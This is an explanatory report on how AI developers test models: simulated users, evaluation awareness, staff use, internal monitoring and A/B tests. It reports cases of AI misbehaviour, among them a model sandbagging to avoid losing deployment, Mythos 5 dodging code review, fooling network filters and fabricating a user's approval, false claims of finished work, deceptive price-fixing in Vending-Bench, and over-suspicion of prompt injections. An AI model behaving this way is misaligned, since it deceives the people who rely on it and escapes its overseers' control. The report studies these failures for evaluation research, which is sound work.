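Developers can try to make simulators more realistic by changing their instructions. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling simulated customers to be less polite brought the results closer to those of real users for some of the groups the simulator had matched badly. But when Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks, some habits became more human while the overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the average error in success rates rose from 18 to 29 points. This small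 experiment shows that correcting a few obvious habits can make the simulation worse overall, though better instructions might still work.

Simulators may work better when they are based on data from real users. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) bases its simulated shoppers on a study of real ones because earlier simulations lacked such data. Zhou and colleagues recommend improving a simulator with one set of human conversations and testing it with another, since it could otherwise score well by imitating the particular people in the test.

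They also recommend a broad comparison of agents with simulators, then repeating a smaller part of it with people to see whether the ranking holds. The ranking matters because developers mostly use simulators to compare versions. If a simulator raised every agent's score by 14 points, it would still identify the best one. Neither study can show whether simulators raise scores evenly, because each tested only one agent with people. Simulators could easily favor some agents over others. An agent that never asks questions, for example, would lose little with a simulated customer who volunteers everything.

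Checking with people is affordable for short tasks. Zhou and colleagues collected three human conversations per task, 495 in total. At the pace Seshadri and colleagues expected, these would take about 77 hours, and participants' time would cost roughly $1,500 at the $20 an hour assumed earlier for laboratory work. Even 100 conversations would give a margin of error of about 9 points, small enough to detect a 14-point exaggeration. Confirming the ranking of two agents that differ by 3 points would take far more conversations.

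### Simulated opinions

Some developers also ask a language model to rate the agent as a customer would. Zhou and colleagues had their participants fill in a survey after each conversation, then had GPT-5.1 rate the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human than participants did, by 55% of the rating scale, and its overall ratings were 18% too high. But it was slightly stricter than participants about whether the agent had completed the task.

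The participants also disagreed with tau-bench's code-based grader. They considered 70.6% of the conversations it had failed to be successful, and 33% of those it had passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Since the grader passed 63.6% of all conversations, these figures imply that it and the participants disagreed about nearly half of them. The overall pass rates don't show this disagreement, because the participants would have passed a similar share, about 68%.

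Zhou and colleagues see this mainly as a weakness of the grader, which accepts only one final state and can't tell a correct refusal from a failure. Some tau-bench tasks are also known to be faulty. But customers can be wrong too, because they can't see the database. If the agent falsely told a participant that a flight was booked, the participant would have had good reason to report success. A developer needs the grading code to find out what the agent did, but also needs real customers to find out what the experience was like, since simulated customers are a poor source for that.

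### Simulated targets of persuasion

The difference between simulated and real people matters most when the test is about influencing people. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes a test in which a model runs a covert campaign on simulated social media for several weeks. The campaign aims either to reduce turnout for a political candidate or to deepen divisions between demographic groups. The model can create accounts, post and track its results, and the software imposes obstacles such as account bans. Anthropic uses a version of the model with reduced safety training because the released versions refuse the task.

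Mythos 5.1 had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 on the two campaigns, compared with 24.0 and 23.5 for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1's scores were in the range Anthropic associates with the higher of its two manipulation-risk tiers. A model in that tier can run a deceptive campaign with less than 10% human oversight, gain people's trust and change their beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

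Anthropic nevertheless classed the result as inconclusive. The scores were close to the maximum, so the test could no longer distinguish between models near the threshold. And Claude played the targets of the campaign, so the test couldn't show whether a real person would come to trust the model or keep a new belief.

Anthropic is right that the test can't measure a model's influence on real people. In Google DeepMind's experiments, a large increase in manipulative language had no clear effect on how much people changed their minds, so a model's text is a poor guide to its influence. But the test could understate that influence as well as overstate it, because Claude, as the simulated user, may be harder to persuade than many people. An inconclusive result therefore doesn't show that the model is below the threshold, and a cautious developer would plan for the possibility that it is above.

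More simulated campaigns won't settle the question. A responsible company wouldn't try to discourage real voters, but it could use a harmless subject to study how people come to trust a model, as Google DeepMind did with invented investment funds. Anthropic is working on a more realistic evaluation. Meanwhile, researchers can still use the simulation to compare how well models plan and organize a campaign, which depends less on how the targets react. Three weeks later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 was more capable in a simulated campaign than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1.

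### Models that recognise a test

Even a perfectly realistic simulated user would be of limited use if the model could tell from other clues that it was being tested. The 2026 overview *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes an extreme example from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior. Of all the models Apollo had seen, Meta's Muse Spark most often mentioned that it was being tested. In its reasoning it named Apollo and METR, and it called some scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", meaning they were built to tempt a model into misbehaving. It still acted covertly and underperformed on purpose to avoid losing its deployment, so recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave well.

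Evaluation awareness seems to be a common result of training. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn describes a small training run in which it increased even though researchers had removed examples showing it. He expects a similar increase at any developer that trains models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

Anthropic measures awareness in its audits by examining a model's internal activity as well as its words. As cheema explains, an investigator with tools for reading this activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. Scores from 2 to 5 mean the evidence of awareness is weak, or the awareness is present but unconnected to the model's actions. A score of 6 or more means the awareness influenced a specific choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36%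 for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported a much higher figure in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The two figures are compatible because AISI counted cases in which the model considered the possibility, while Anthropic counted only those in which awareness influenced a choice. The scenarios also differed.

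cheema objects that neither the size nor the direction of the effect is clear from Anthropic's card. A model that suspects a test might refuse a harmful request it would otherwise have accepted. It might also do something harmful because it thinks nobody real will suffer, as Mythos 5 may have done in the July incidents. In the first case the audit makes the model look safer than it is, and in the second it makes the model look more dangerous.

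The prevalence of awareness alone isn't enough to tell how much misbehavior the audit missed. Suppose Mythos 5.2 behaved perfectly whenever awareness influenced a choice, and that awareness was equally likely to do so in every scenario. All the misbehavior in the audit would then come from the other 57% of transcripts, and the rate without awareness would be about 1.75 times the measured rate, a fairly modest correction. But awareness is probably more common in scenarios that offer an obvious chance to do serious harm. If the model recognised nearly all of those as tests, the audit could miss most of its serious misbehavior, even with the same overall figure of 43%.

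Researchers can measure the effect more directly by changing a model's awareness that it is being tested and observing how its behavior changes. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes a method that finds internal activity linked to test awareness, then strengthens or weakens it while the model works. Another version of the paper, *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, reports that this significantly changed safety behavior, but in different ways for different models, so a correction calculated for one model can't be applied to another. Anthropic has used a similar approach, and its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a section on suppressing this kind of awareness.

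Reading a model's reasoning is a less reliable way to estimate the effect. One researcher ran six models about 32,000 times for *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Test-like wording in the prompt predicted changes in refusals better than mentions of a test in the model's reasoning did. The result is only a correlation, but it suggests that developers should also check their own prompts for such wording.

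### Replaying real conversations

A developer can remove many of those clues by testing with material from real use. OpenAI's method of replaying old ChatGPT conversations, described in the first section, does this well. It also solves part of the problem with simulated customers, because the messages come from real people, who leave out details and change the subject.

AISI has used real tasks to investigate how models recognise a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which a model works as a research assistant in a simulated AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. The software is based on Petri, a tool for automated audits released by Anthropic, but AISI reports that models suspect a test much less often than with Petri itself. AISI also summarised tasks from its staff's use of Claude Code and ran them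 in the simulated company. If a model recognises a test even when the task is real, something else in the setup must be revealing it.

A replay is hard to continue past the new answer, because the recorded person can't react to it. Suppose a user asked for help with a headache, the old model asked how long it had lasted, and the user replied "three days". If the new model instead asks about other symptoms, "three days" no longer makes sense. The developer can stop after the new answer, as OpenAI does, or have a simulated user continue the conversation. Using a simulated user allows a longer test but brings back the problems of simulation.

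Recordings become less informative as conversations get longer. If each new answer has a 5% chance of changing what the person says next, only about 36% of conversations will still match the recording after 20 answers. A developer can replay the twentieth answer on its own, but the first 19 will still be the old model's. The replay therefore can't show whether the new model would have detected signs of a crisis in the third message or encouraged a delusion from the start. This makes replays least informative about the gradual failures that make long conversations dangerous.

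Simulated users work better for coding agents, whose users may give one instruction and leave the agent to work for hours. The user's reactions then matter less, but the developer needs a working copy of the files and tools, because a new model will run different commands and those commands must return real results.

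## What do a developer's own staff notice by working with a model?

Employees who use an unreleased model in their own work give it real files and tools, which a simulated test has to imitate. They also know what they wanted, so they can often tell when the model says it succeeded but didn't.

Some staff run set checks, such as OpenAI's "vibe checks", in which specialists spend time with a candidate model. Others do their ordinary work with the model and mention anything odd. Developers also have another model read the records of this work, because people overlook things or don't bother to report them. Most of the published detail comes from Anthropic.

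### Set exercises with specialists

Anthropic's biology exercises show what specialists can add to automated scores. The participants may come from outside the company, but the method is the same as in a staff check. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic gave two-person teams two days to work on a plant disease problem with the model. Expert graders estimated that the teams' output represented 40 to 95 working days. Mythos 5 also had the best overall results on an automated test of virus shell design.

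The people who worked with the model also found serious weaknesses. It tended to accept a user's plan instead of questioning it, and it carried out plans even after detecting flaws in them. Its timelines were so optimistic that reviewers repeatedly made it revise them. These weaknesses helped persuade Anthropic that Mythos 5 could not yet replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons. The virus-shell test could not have revealed these weaknesses because it never gave the model a flawed plan to object to.

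A similar exercise with Mythos 5.2 found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", according to the system card, which Mowshowitz quotes. For example, the model overestimated the originality of a minor variation on existing work. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. This is only their opinion, and testing it would require a control group working without the model.

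### Failures in daily work

Anthropic also examined 886 uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5 in its employees' daily work. Claude screened the transcripts for clear, fixable problems and for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. The table lists five groups of problems, with one of Anthropic's examples for each.

| Problem | Uses affected | Example | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
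| Stated a guess as fact | 41 (4.6%) | Called a software release healthy after checking for one type of error | A production incident |
| Reported work as done or checked when it wasn't | 16 (1.8%) | Described a revenue report as "verified end-to-end" without running it | The employee ran it, and it failed |
| Worked around a block | 9 (1.0%) | Tried to credit its code to a person to avoid a second review | A permission check |
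| Ignored an instruction or required step | 4 (0.5%) | Risked taking over an employee's browser during a video meeting | The model found a safer method in its own notes |
| Invented details | 3 (0.3%) | Reported a security flaw from a test it had never run | The employee questioned it |

The software release shows why long projects matter. An employee had just switched on a change to a live service and asked Mythos 5 to watch for problems. The model reported that all was well, but it was searching for the wrong type of error while 77,000 errors of another type accumulated. It later attributed an alert to the change, and the employee asked if it was sure. The alert had gone off about three and a half minutes before the change. The session ran to more than 480 turns, and by the model's count, the employee caught a real mistake three times during the review by questioning what it said.

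Mythos 5's attempt to avoid a second review depended on real permissions at Anthropic, which required two approvals for code written by an AI agent but only one for code written by a person. In an earlier session, the model had left itself a note to always name the human as the author, and it acted on the note when an employee asked for help getting some changes approved quickly. A test that starts with an empty memory can't reveal a bad habit the model has written down for itself, and a tester could add such a note only if they thought of it first.

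These counts are probably too low. If the employee had accepted the revenue report without running it, the transcript would have contained a confident claim of success and no error message. A careful reader could still have noticed that the model never ran the report, but the failure would have been much easier to miss. But the screening model may have flagged some harmless behavior, which would inflate the counts.

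Anthropic uses this kind of evidence to judge a model's abilities as well as its faults. Its recent models had beaten the best human results on many of its automated AI research tasks, so it no longer relied on those tasks to decide whether a model could replace its researchers. For Mythos 5, the most important evidence was how the model performed in the company's daily work.

This gives the developer's staff a lot of influence over a decision in which they have an interest. Mowshowitz complains that such decisions are based on "vibes", though he thinks most of them turn out well. He disputes Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The mistakes in the table aren't enough to settle this dispute, because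 a model could still make researchers much faster without being able to replace them.

### Monitoring staff use

Automated monitoring of staff use has expanded quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) reports that an older model, Sonnet 4, checked about 10% of the new model's actions in Claude Code. Sonnet 4 occasionally found code with weaker security settings than intended, or changes to an internal system that nobody had explicitly requested. The new model had not tried to hide these actions, but this is only mildly reassuring because a monitor is less likely to catch well-hidden actions.

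A 10% sample is enough to find common problems but not rare ones. Even a perfect monitor would have a 90% chance of missing a problem that happened once, and a 35% chance of missing one that happened ten times. By June 2026, Anthropic was monitoring most of its internal traffic, including both test transcripts and ordinary work.

The monitor detected Mythos 5 getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. In one case, the model disguised the destination of a web request to get past a network filter. In another, a security rule blocked commands containing the word "git", so the model stored the word under the name "G" and used that instead.

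This rate is per completion, while the table shows the model working around a block in 1% of uses. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because one use can contain hundreds of completions. If the 886 uses averaged 200 completions each and every workaround took one completion, the nine cases would come to about 0.005% of completions. The definitions and the mix of traffic also differ, so the figures can't be compared exactly. The rate per use is more informative for an employee deciding how closely to supervise the model.

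### Where staff reports and audits differ

Staff, monitors and automated audits often give different impressions of the same model. For example, staff and outside pilot users reported rare cases in which Mythos 5 imagined that a user had approved a risky action. The monitor found a case in which the model fabricated a user's message confirming a change to an experiment, then made the change. The audit did check whether models misrepresented earlier messages, but it rated Mythos 5's general honesty about as good as that of recent Claude models or better, a rating that doesn't rule out a few serious cases.

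For Sonnet 5, the behavior was getting around limits on internet access. Outside pilot users reported that the model was too eager to find workarounds when they had deliberately withheld a tool. The monitor also found it trying to bypass a network filter during evaluations, sometimes successfully. However, according to Anthropic's card, Sonnet 5 made significantly fewer unprompted attempts to probe the boundaries of its environment in the audit than Sonnet 4.6 did. The findings are compatible because the audit compared two models, while the monitor was used to find individual incidents.

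Staff also complained that Sonnet 5 was too quick to suspect prompt injections. In Anthropic's automated test of browser use, professional red-teamers' attacks succeeded in 0.93% of attempts against Sonnet 5 and 50.7% against Sonnet 4.6. Both figures are for models that reasoned before answering and had no extra safeguards. The same caution may explain both the complaints and the low success rate. The attack test alone would show a large improvement, but a developer that acted only on the complaints might make the model less cautious and lose part of that improvement.

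Staff and outside users of Mythos 5 also said that it sometimes stopped complex tasks early for no clear reason. Anthropic's later analysis of the model's internal activity suggested that in some cases the model attributed stopping to fatigue or a limited budget of text, but didn't tell the user. People noticed the behavior because they needed the finished work, but they could not have found this explanation by reading the model's answers.

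Staff observations can also get lost before publication. Anthropic gave an earlier model, Mythos Preview, access to many of its internal chat channels and asked it to compare the discussions with a draft of the Sonnet 5 assessment. The model judged the draft fair overall but found that it didn't fully reflect a pattern staff had called "approval-shortcutting". It also noted that most of the behavior the audit flagged had appeared only under deliberate pressure. Staff may never see such behavior, partly because ordinary work lacks that pressure.

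For Mythos 5, Anthropic added 86 audit scenarios that began with real internal sessions in which a model would have had a good opportunity to undermine the company or its safety work. In September, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported that the company had expanded its alignment testing to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. Opus 5.5 had the best audit scores of any model Anthropic had tested.

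### A shop in the office

In an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, helped run the experiment and did the physical work. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The model chose the stock, set the prices, searched the web for suppliers and dealt with customers through Slack, the chat software Anthropic used.

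The shop lost money, and many of the model's mistakes came from its conversations with customers. Employees talked it into giving them discounts and free items. After one person asked for a tungsten cube, others did too, and the model stocked metal cubes and sold them at a loss. It did not accept an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. For a while, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. The model agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

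Stranger problems appeared over a longer period. At the end of March, the model described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning, it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

Andon Labs had already built Vending-Bench, a simulation of such a business in which a model runs a vending machine for months of simulated time. In the original version, software calculated sales from factors such as price and season, and customers couldn't ask for a discount. A model could therefore do well on the benchmark and still give away its profits in a real office.

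Simulation lets researchers run the same business many times with different models, whereas Project Vend's first phase was a single run with one model. It can also reveal misconduct that the office shop gave little opportunity for, such as price-fixing, since the shop had no competitor to make agreements with. *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), an outside summary, reports that Opus 4.6 earned $8,017 in Vending-Bench 2, 46% more than the previous best of $5,478. The model also went to greater lengths to win, and its tactics included deception and agreements to fix prices, which a developer looking only at the improved earnings would have missed.

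The office customers weren't typical either, since they worked for an AI company, knew how to persuade language models and enjoyed trying. Their behavior probably made the shop look worse than it would have in an ordinary office, though a shop open to the public would also attract people trying to pay less. In a later phase, newer models with better tools and stricter procedures ran the business more profitably, but staff still found gaps in the model's knowledge. It was ready to agree to a fixed price for a future delivery of onions until an employee pointed out that the United States had banned trading in onion futures in 1958.

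### Who the testers are

A developer's staff are much better than most people at getting good work out of a model. Anthropic says getting the best scientific work from its models still takes expertise in both the scientific field and the use of language models, and that performance falls quickly when the user guides the model badly. Staff experience may therefore overstate how useful the model will be to the public. Staff are also better at catching mistakes. An engineer can run a revenue report to check it, while a small-business owner may send it to the bank without checking it.

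Staff also use models for a narrow range of work. The monitored use of Sonnet 4.5 was mostly ordinary software engineering. Few employees will ask a company model for help during a mental health crisis, especially when their employer would read the transcript. Mythos 5 did worse than earlier models on some tests of conversations about suicide and self-harm, but this wasn't among the main themes in feedback from staff or outside pilot users. Anthropic found the problem through dedicated evaluations and largely corrected it by changing the model's standing instructions in its consumer product.

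Employees want the product to succeed, and a model that helps them finish their work is easy to like. Anthropic's staff preferred the version of Mythos 5 that the company now regrets releasing. Employees may also use different software from the public, as happened with Claude Code.

Informal reports are hard to weigh because nobody knows how much staff used the model. Staff made hundreds of observations about Sonnet 4.5, but 300 complaints would mean something different after 3,000 tasks than after three million. Ten people may also report the same memorable failure while nobody mentions a common but minor one. Anthropic says that some of the feedback on Sonnet 5 didn't match the trends it found when it measured similar behavior. A mismatch doesn't show which is wrong, since the measurement may have covered different situations. OpenAI had the same difficulty in 2025, when some expert testers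 said the new GPT-4o felt slightly off but the numbers looked good.

A developer can make staff reports more useful by recording how many tasks each person completed and asking about a random sample of those tasks. Anthropic's figure of 886 uses is a partial example, because it gives a total against which to compare the number of failures.

### Harm before release

An unreleased model can do damage as soon as staff start using it, because it may have access to the company's code, its live services and the software it uses to test other models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that, for several kinds of misalignment, catastrophic harm is more likely to come from use inside the company than from outside use. Testing can cause harm too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6, which happened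 the month before the model's release.

Anthropic and OpenAI now review models before giving employees access. Anthropic also uses isolated environments and software that blocks some actions as they happen. A monitor that reads transcripts afterwards can't restore a deleted file or retract a published package. It may also miss the action, and Anthropic's monitor mostly missed Mythos 5's attack through PyPI.

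Restricting staff access to a model reduces the possible harm, but it also gives the developer fewer chances to find what its evaluations missed, as OpenAI's staff did with one model. Before release, Anthropic used Sonnet 5 so little outside evaluations that the company considered its monitoring less informative than usual.

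## What do A/B tests measure, and what do they leave out?

A developer's staff are few and unusual, so a model that suits them may not suit millions of other people. An A/B test checks this on randomly chosen users of the live product. It gives the best available evidence of how a change affects what people do, but the developer still has to decide which behavior shows that people are better off.

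### How an A/B test works

Microsoft's tests of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, follow the usual design. Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* how a single model replaced several that suggested code as a programmer typed. For each test, they picked a small fraction of eligible users, randomly assigned half to the current version and half to the candidate, and compared the groups after 5 to 14 days.

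Before a test starts, the developer chooses a primary metric, which the change should improve, and guardrail metrics, which it must not worsen. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) gives an example from Spotify in which the primary metric is minutes of music played, and a guardrail on podcast minutes shows whether music is simply replacing podcasts. Microsoft tested ads with extra links on its search engine, Bing (2013), and found that revenue rose while measures of users' experience got worse.

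Choosing the metrics in advance also stops the developer from highlighting only those that happened to improve. Gong and colleagues report 12 metrics per test. If a change had no effect and the metrics were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% significance level would be 46%. One of their main results, a 10% fall in dismissed suggestions, is no longer statistically significant after a correction for the 12 metrics.

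The developer also has to work out how many users the test needs. Fin, a customer-service agent, now resolves 76% of the conversations it handles. Detecting a rise to 77% would take about 28,000 conversations per version, by the formula used earlier for automated trials. A company with 100,000 conversations a day that sent 5% to each version would need six days. The team at Fin recommends running tests for whole weeks, because Monday's customers differ from Saturday's, and not stopping before the planned end. If two versions are equally good, a team that checks every day for ten days and stops at the first significant result will declare a false winner about 19% of the time.

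Developers usually introduce the change gradually. Fin may first run a new version invisibly on live traffic to check for errors and delays, then show it to 1% of customers, then to more.

Automated tests can't replace A/B tests, because the result of an A/B test depends on what people do with the model's output. A grader can check whether suggested code works, but not whether the programmer wanted it at that moment. Jain writes in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that Cursor, which makes another coding assistant, uses live experiments to catch output that looks correct to a grader but feels worse to a developer.

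### Offline scores and live results

Offline evaluations and A/B tests of the same feature can give very different results. *Improving agent with semantic search*, by Heule, Jia and Jain, reports that semantic search, which finds code by its meaning instead of its exact wording, made Cursor's agents 12.5% more accurate on an offline set of questions about code. In an A/B test, the amount of the agent's code that users kept rose by only 0.3%, or 2.6% in projects with at least 1,000 files.

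Both results can be right. The offline test measures what the tool can do when it is needed, while the A/B test measures how much difference it makes to the product, where many requests don't need a search. If one request in ten did, an average gain of 0.3% would mean a gain of 3% on those requests.

Microsoft's offline and live tests of a new Copilot model gave opposite results. The model raised the score on a multi-line code completion benchmark from 75.9% to 82.3%. But in the live test, users dismissed 12% more suggestions, and the amount of suggested code still in place 30 seconds after they accepted it fell by 13%. Part of the explanation is that the offline test compared the new model with its predecessor alone, whereas the live test compared it with the predecessor working alongside a separate code completion model.

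Gong and colleagues then kept the same model but changed the editor software around it, for example so that ignored suggestions would not reappear in another form. In the next test, users dismissed 10% fewer suggestions, and the loss of retained code shrank to 3%, which was not statistically significant. A benchmark of the model alone could not have predicted this improvement.

They also compared offline scores with live results across 20 candidates. None of the 18 correlations they report was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This is weak evidence that the benchmarks were useless, because the researchers analysed the project's two phases separately, with at most ten candidates in each. With ten candidates, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant even before the correction. One benchmark's scores did tend to rise along with dismissals, perhaps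 because a model that makes more suggestions produces more good ones and more annoying ones.

Offline scores can predict live results better if developers calibrate them against past experiments. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, did this at Meta for a conversational assistant. They trained a classifier to predict whether a user would return within six hours, scored each candidate version's answers on 4,832 fixed examples, and used earlier A/B tests to convert the scores into predicted changes in engagement. Without further adjustment, they checked the predictions against 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. Calibration reduced the number of predictions in the wrong direction from 31 to zero.

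This lets a developer save scarce live tests for the most promising candidates. But the method predicts how much people will use the assistant, which isn't the same as how much it helps them.

Offline tests can also favor the model that developers used to write them. In *Turning Fails into Features*, Wilinski and Balocco (2025) report that models their team at the automation company Zapier considered stronger did worse on its internal tests. Many of the tests checked for the next step the old model would have taken, so a new model could fail by reaching the right result in a different way.

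*A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi and Ushiku, 2026) shows that an A/B test can pick the worse of two algorithms more often than an offline evaluation does. An offline evaluation runs both algorithms on the same data, so an unusual batch tends to shift both scores the same way and cancel out of the comparison, as it does when two models answer the same test questions. An A/B test gives each algorithm a different group of people, so differences between the groups may not cancel out.

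Sometimes benchmarks and A/B tests both miss a problem. Microsoft's staff noticed that an early Copilot model wrote the right code but put it a line or more away from where it belonged. Neither the benchmarks nor the A/B metrics had captured this, so the team built 19 test cases from failures that staff had found.

### Metrics that rise for the wrong reason

A bug at Bing once gave users very poor search results. Kohavi (2012) reports that different searches per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. A team that judged the test by these two figures would have kept the bug. People presumably had to search again, and the ads looked better next to bad results.

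Makers of AI products have found similar problems. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the original Copilot aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, until the company realized that this could favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It added a measure of how many characters users keep, but that measure is also biased.

| Metric | How it can rise without helping users | Described by |
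|---|---|---|
| Searches per user | Poor results make people search again | Kohavi |
| Share of suggestions accepted | The model offers mostly short, simple suggestions | GitHub |
| Characters accepted and kept | Suggestions get longer, though users keep the same share of them | Gong and colleagues |
| Conversations resolved without a human | The agent makes it harder to reach a human | Fin |

### Rare and slow harm

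Suppose a new version seriously harms 1 user in 10,000. A test group of 100,000 would contain about ten such users. Even if all ten went from satisfied to dissatisfied, the satisfaction rate would fall by only 0.01 percentage points. If about 80% of users are satisfied, chance alone typically makes two groups of this size differ by about 0.18 points. Detecting the fall reliably would take about 250 million users in each group.

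A/B tests can also miss slow effects, and adding more users doesn't help. Microsoft counts how many characters of a suggestion remain 30 seconds and five minutes after a programmer accepts it, so code that causes a fault a month later still counts as a success. Early reactions may also fade. A one-week version of Kirk and colleagues' four-week study would have exaggerated the appeal of the warm models and missed the later growth in reliance.

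### When users like the fault

Larger and longer tests may not help if users prefer the harmful version. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, or excessive agreement or flattery, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 models questions about personal dilemmas and wrongdoing. The models sided with the writer an average of 51% of the time on posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

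They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these dilemmas and read a reply that either supported or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. The sycophantic model endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

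After the live chat, people who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the model more and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Across the three experiments, participants rated sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. Giving the answers a neutral, machine-like style or telling people they came from an AI did not significantly reduce the effect on their judgment.

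A developer that ran this as an A/B test, with ratings and return visits as its metrics, would probably have released the sycophantic model. More participants would only have made the developer more confident in the wrong choice. The flattering GPT-4o also did well in OpenAI's A/B test. Some of the harm also falls on people outside the test, whom user-based metrics don't cover. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% apologised or admitted fault after non-sycophantic advice, compared with 50% after sycophantic advice.

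The experiments have limits. In the live chat, some participants may have been right, so greater confidence wasn't necessarily a mistake. It was more clearly a mistake in the imagined dilemmas, where a community had already judged the behavior to be wrong. The experiments had no neutral model for comparison, so the critical model could account for part of the difference. Cheng and colleagues also measured people's intention to return after a single conversation, and users might tire of flattery over several weeks.

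### Public votes

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, measures which models people prefer without testing them inside a product. Anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each one a strength *s* and sets the probability that model A beats model B at *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)). The site can therefore rank two models that have never been paired by using their results against shared opponents.

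Voting can compare rival companies' models, which one company's A/B test can't easily do. But voters react to a single exchange and may never run the code or follow the advice, whereas an A/B test can record whether people keep using a version. Voting is probably even more vulnerable to flattery than A/B testing, because it records only immediate preference.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million votes on 243 models and found that the site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each had a score with a standard error of 5 points, the best score would be about 10 points too high on average. Scoring the winner again with new votes would remove this advantage. A/B testing has the same problem. Gong and colleagues acknowledge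 that choosing among 24 candidates by their live results may have inflated the gains they report.

Large companies also received more data, which developers can use to train their models. Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared about 30%. In one experiment, raising the share of the site's data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

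After Cohere raised its concerns, the site promised, in a policy published in December 2024, to show models at consistent rates. Singh and colleagues still found large differences in these rates and called for limits on private testing and a ban on withdrawing scores. Their data end in April 2025, so these figures may not describe the site today.

### Better metrics and longer tests

Developers can repair some of these faults. Bing now weighs revenue against measures such as how often people come back, according to the textbook chapter *introduction and motivation*. Tracking return visits should catch a bug like the one that drove up searches, since people who keep getting bad results have a reason to leave.

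Counting a rare harm directly is much more sensitive than looking for its effect on an average. If reviewers found ten serious cases among 100,000 users of the new version and none among as many users of the old one, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 500 times. Detecting a doubling from 1 in 10,000 would take about 235,000 users per group, by the calculation used for interaction studies, and a large product has that many users. But counting works only for harms that leave some trace in the conversation or in a later complaint.

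Separate results for different groups of users can reveal a problem that affects only one group, though more comparisons mean more false alarms. To detect slow effects, a developer can keep a small group on the old version for several months. This is harder when new models arrive every few weeks, because the comparison then measures the combined effect of several changes.

Neither remedy reliably fixes a fault that users like. To fix one, the developer needs a measure that doesn't depend on users' approval, such as the share of cases in which a model defends behavior that most people consider wrong. A test battery can measure this, and the developer can reject a change that does badly on it, even if the A/B result is good. The team at Fin has held back changes that clearly raised the resolution rate because judge models found problems in the conversations, such as worse handoffs to human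 staff.

### Exposing users to an untested version

Users in an A/B test often don't know they are in one, whereas people in an interaction study agree to take part and researchers can explain everything to them afterwards. A/B tests also assign users at random, regardless of who is vulnerable. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) describes live tests that began only when offline results were promising and the deployment met legal requirements, since the models could affect millions of people. GitHub runs more than 4,000 offline tests and tries major changes to Copilot on its own employees.

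Developers have to run safety checks before an A/B test partly because the test is bad at detecting rare harm. Anthropic points out that A/B tests can only test changes that the developer deploys. In the example above, the developer would harm ten people and learn almost nothing from the satisfaction rate.

A live test can count a failure as a success. In 2024, the team at Fin tried giving its agent the full history of each conversation, and the agent started telling customers that it had processed refunds, which it had no way to do. A judge model that looks for unsupported claims flagged the problem, and the team blocked the release. An A/B test might have missed it at first, because Fin can count a conversation as resolved if the customer doesn't need a human afterwards. A customer who believes the refund is on its way has no reason to ask for a human.

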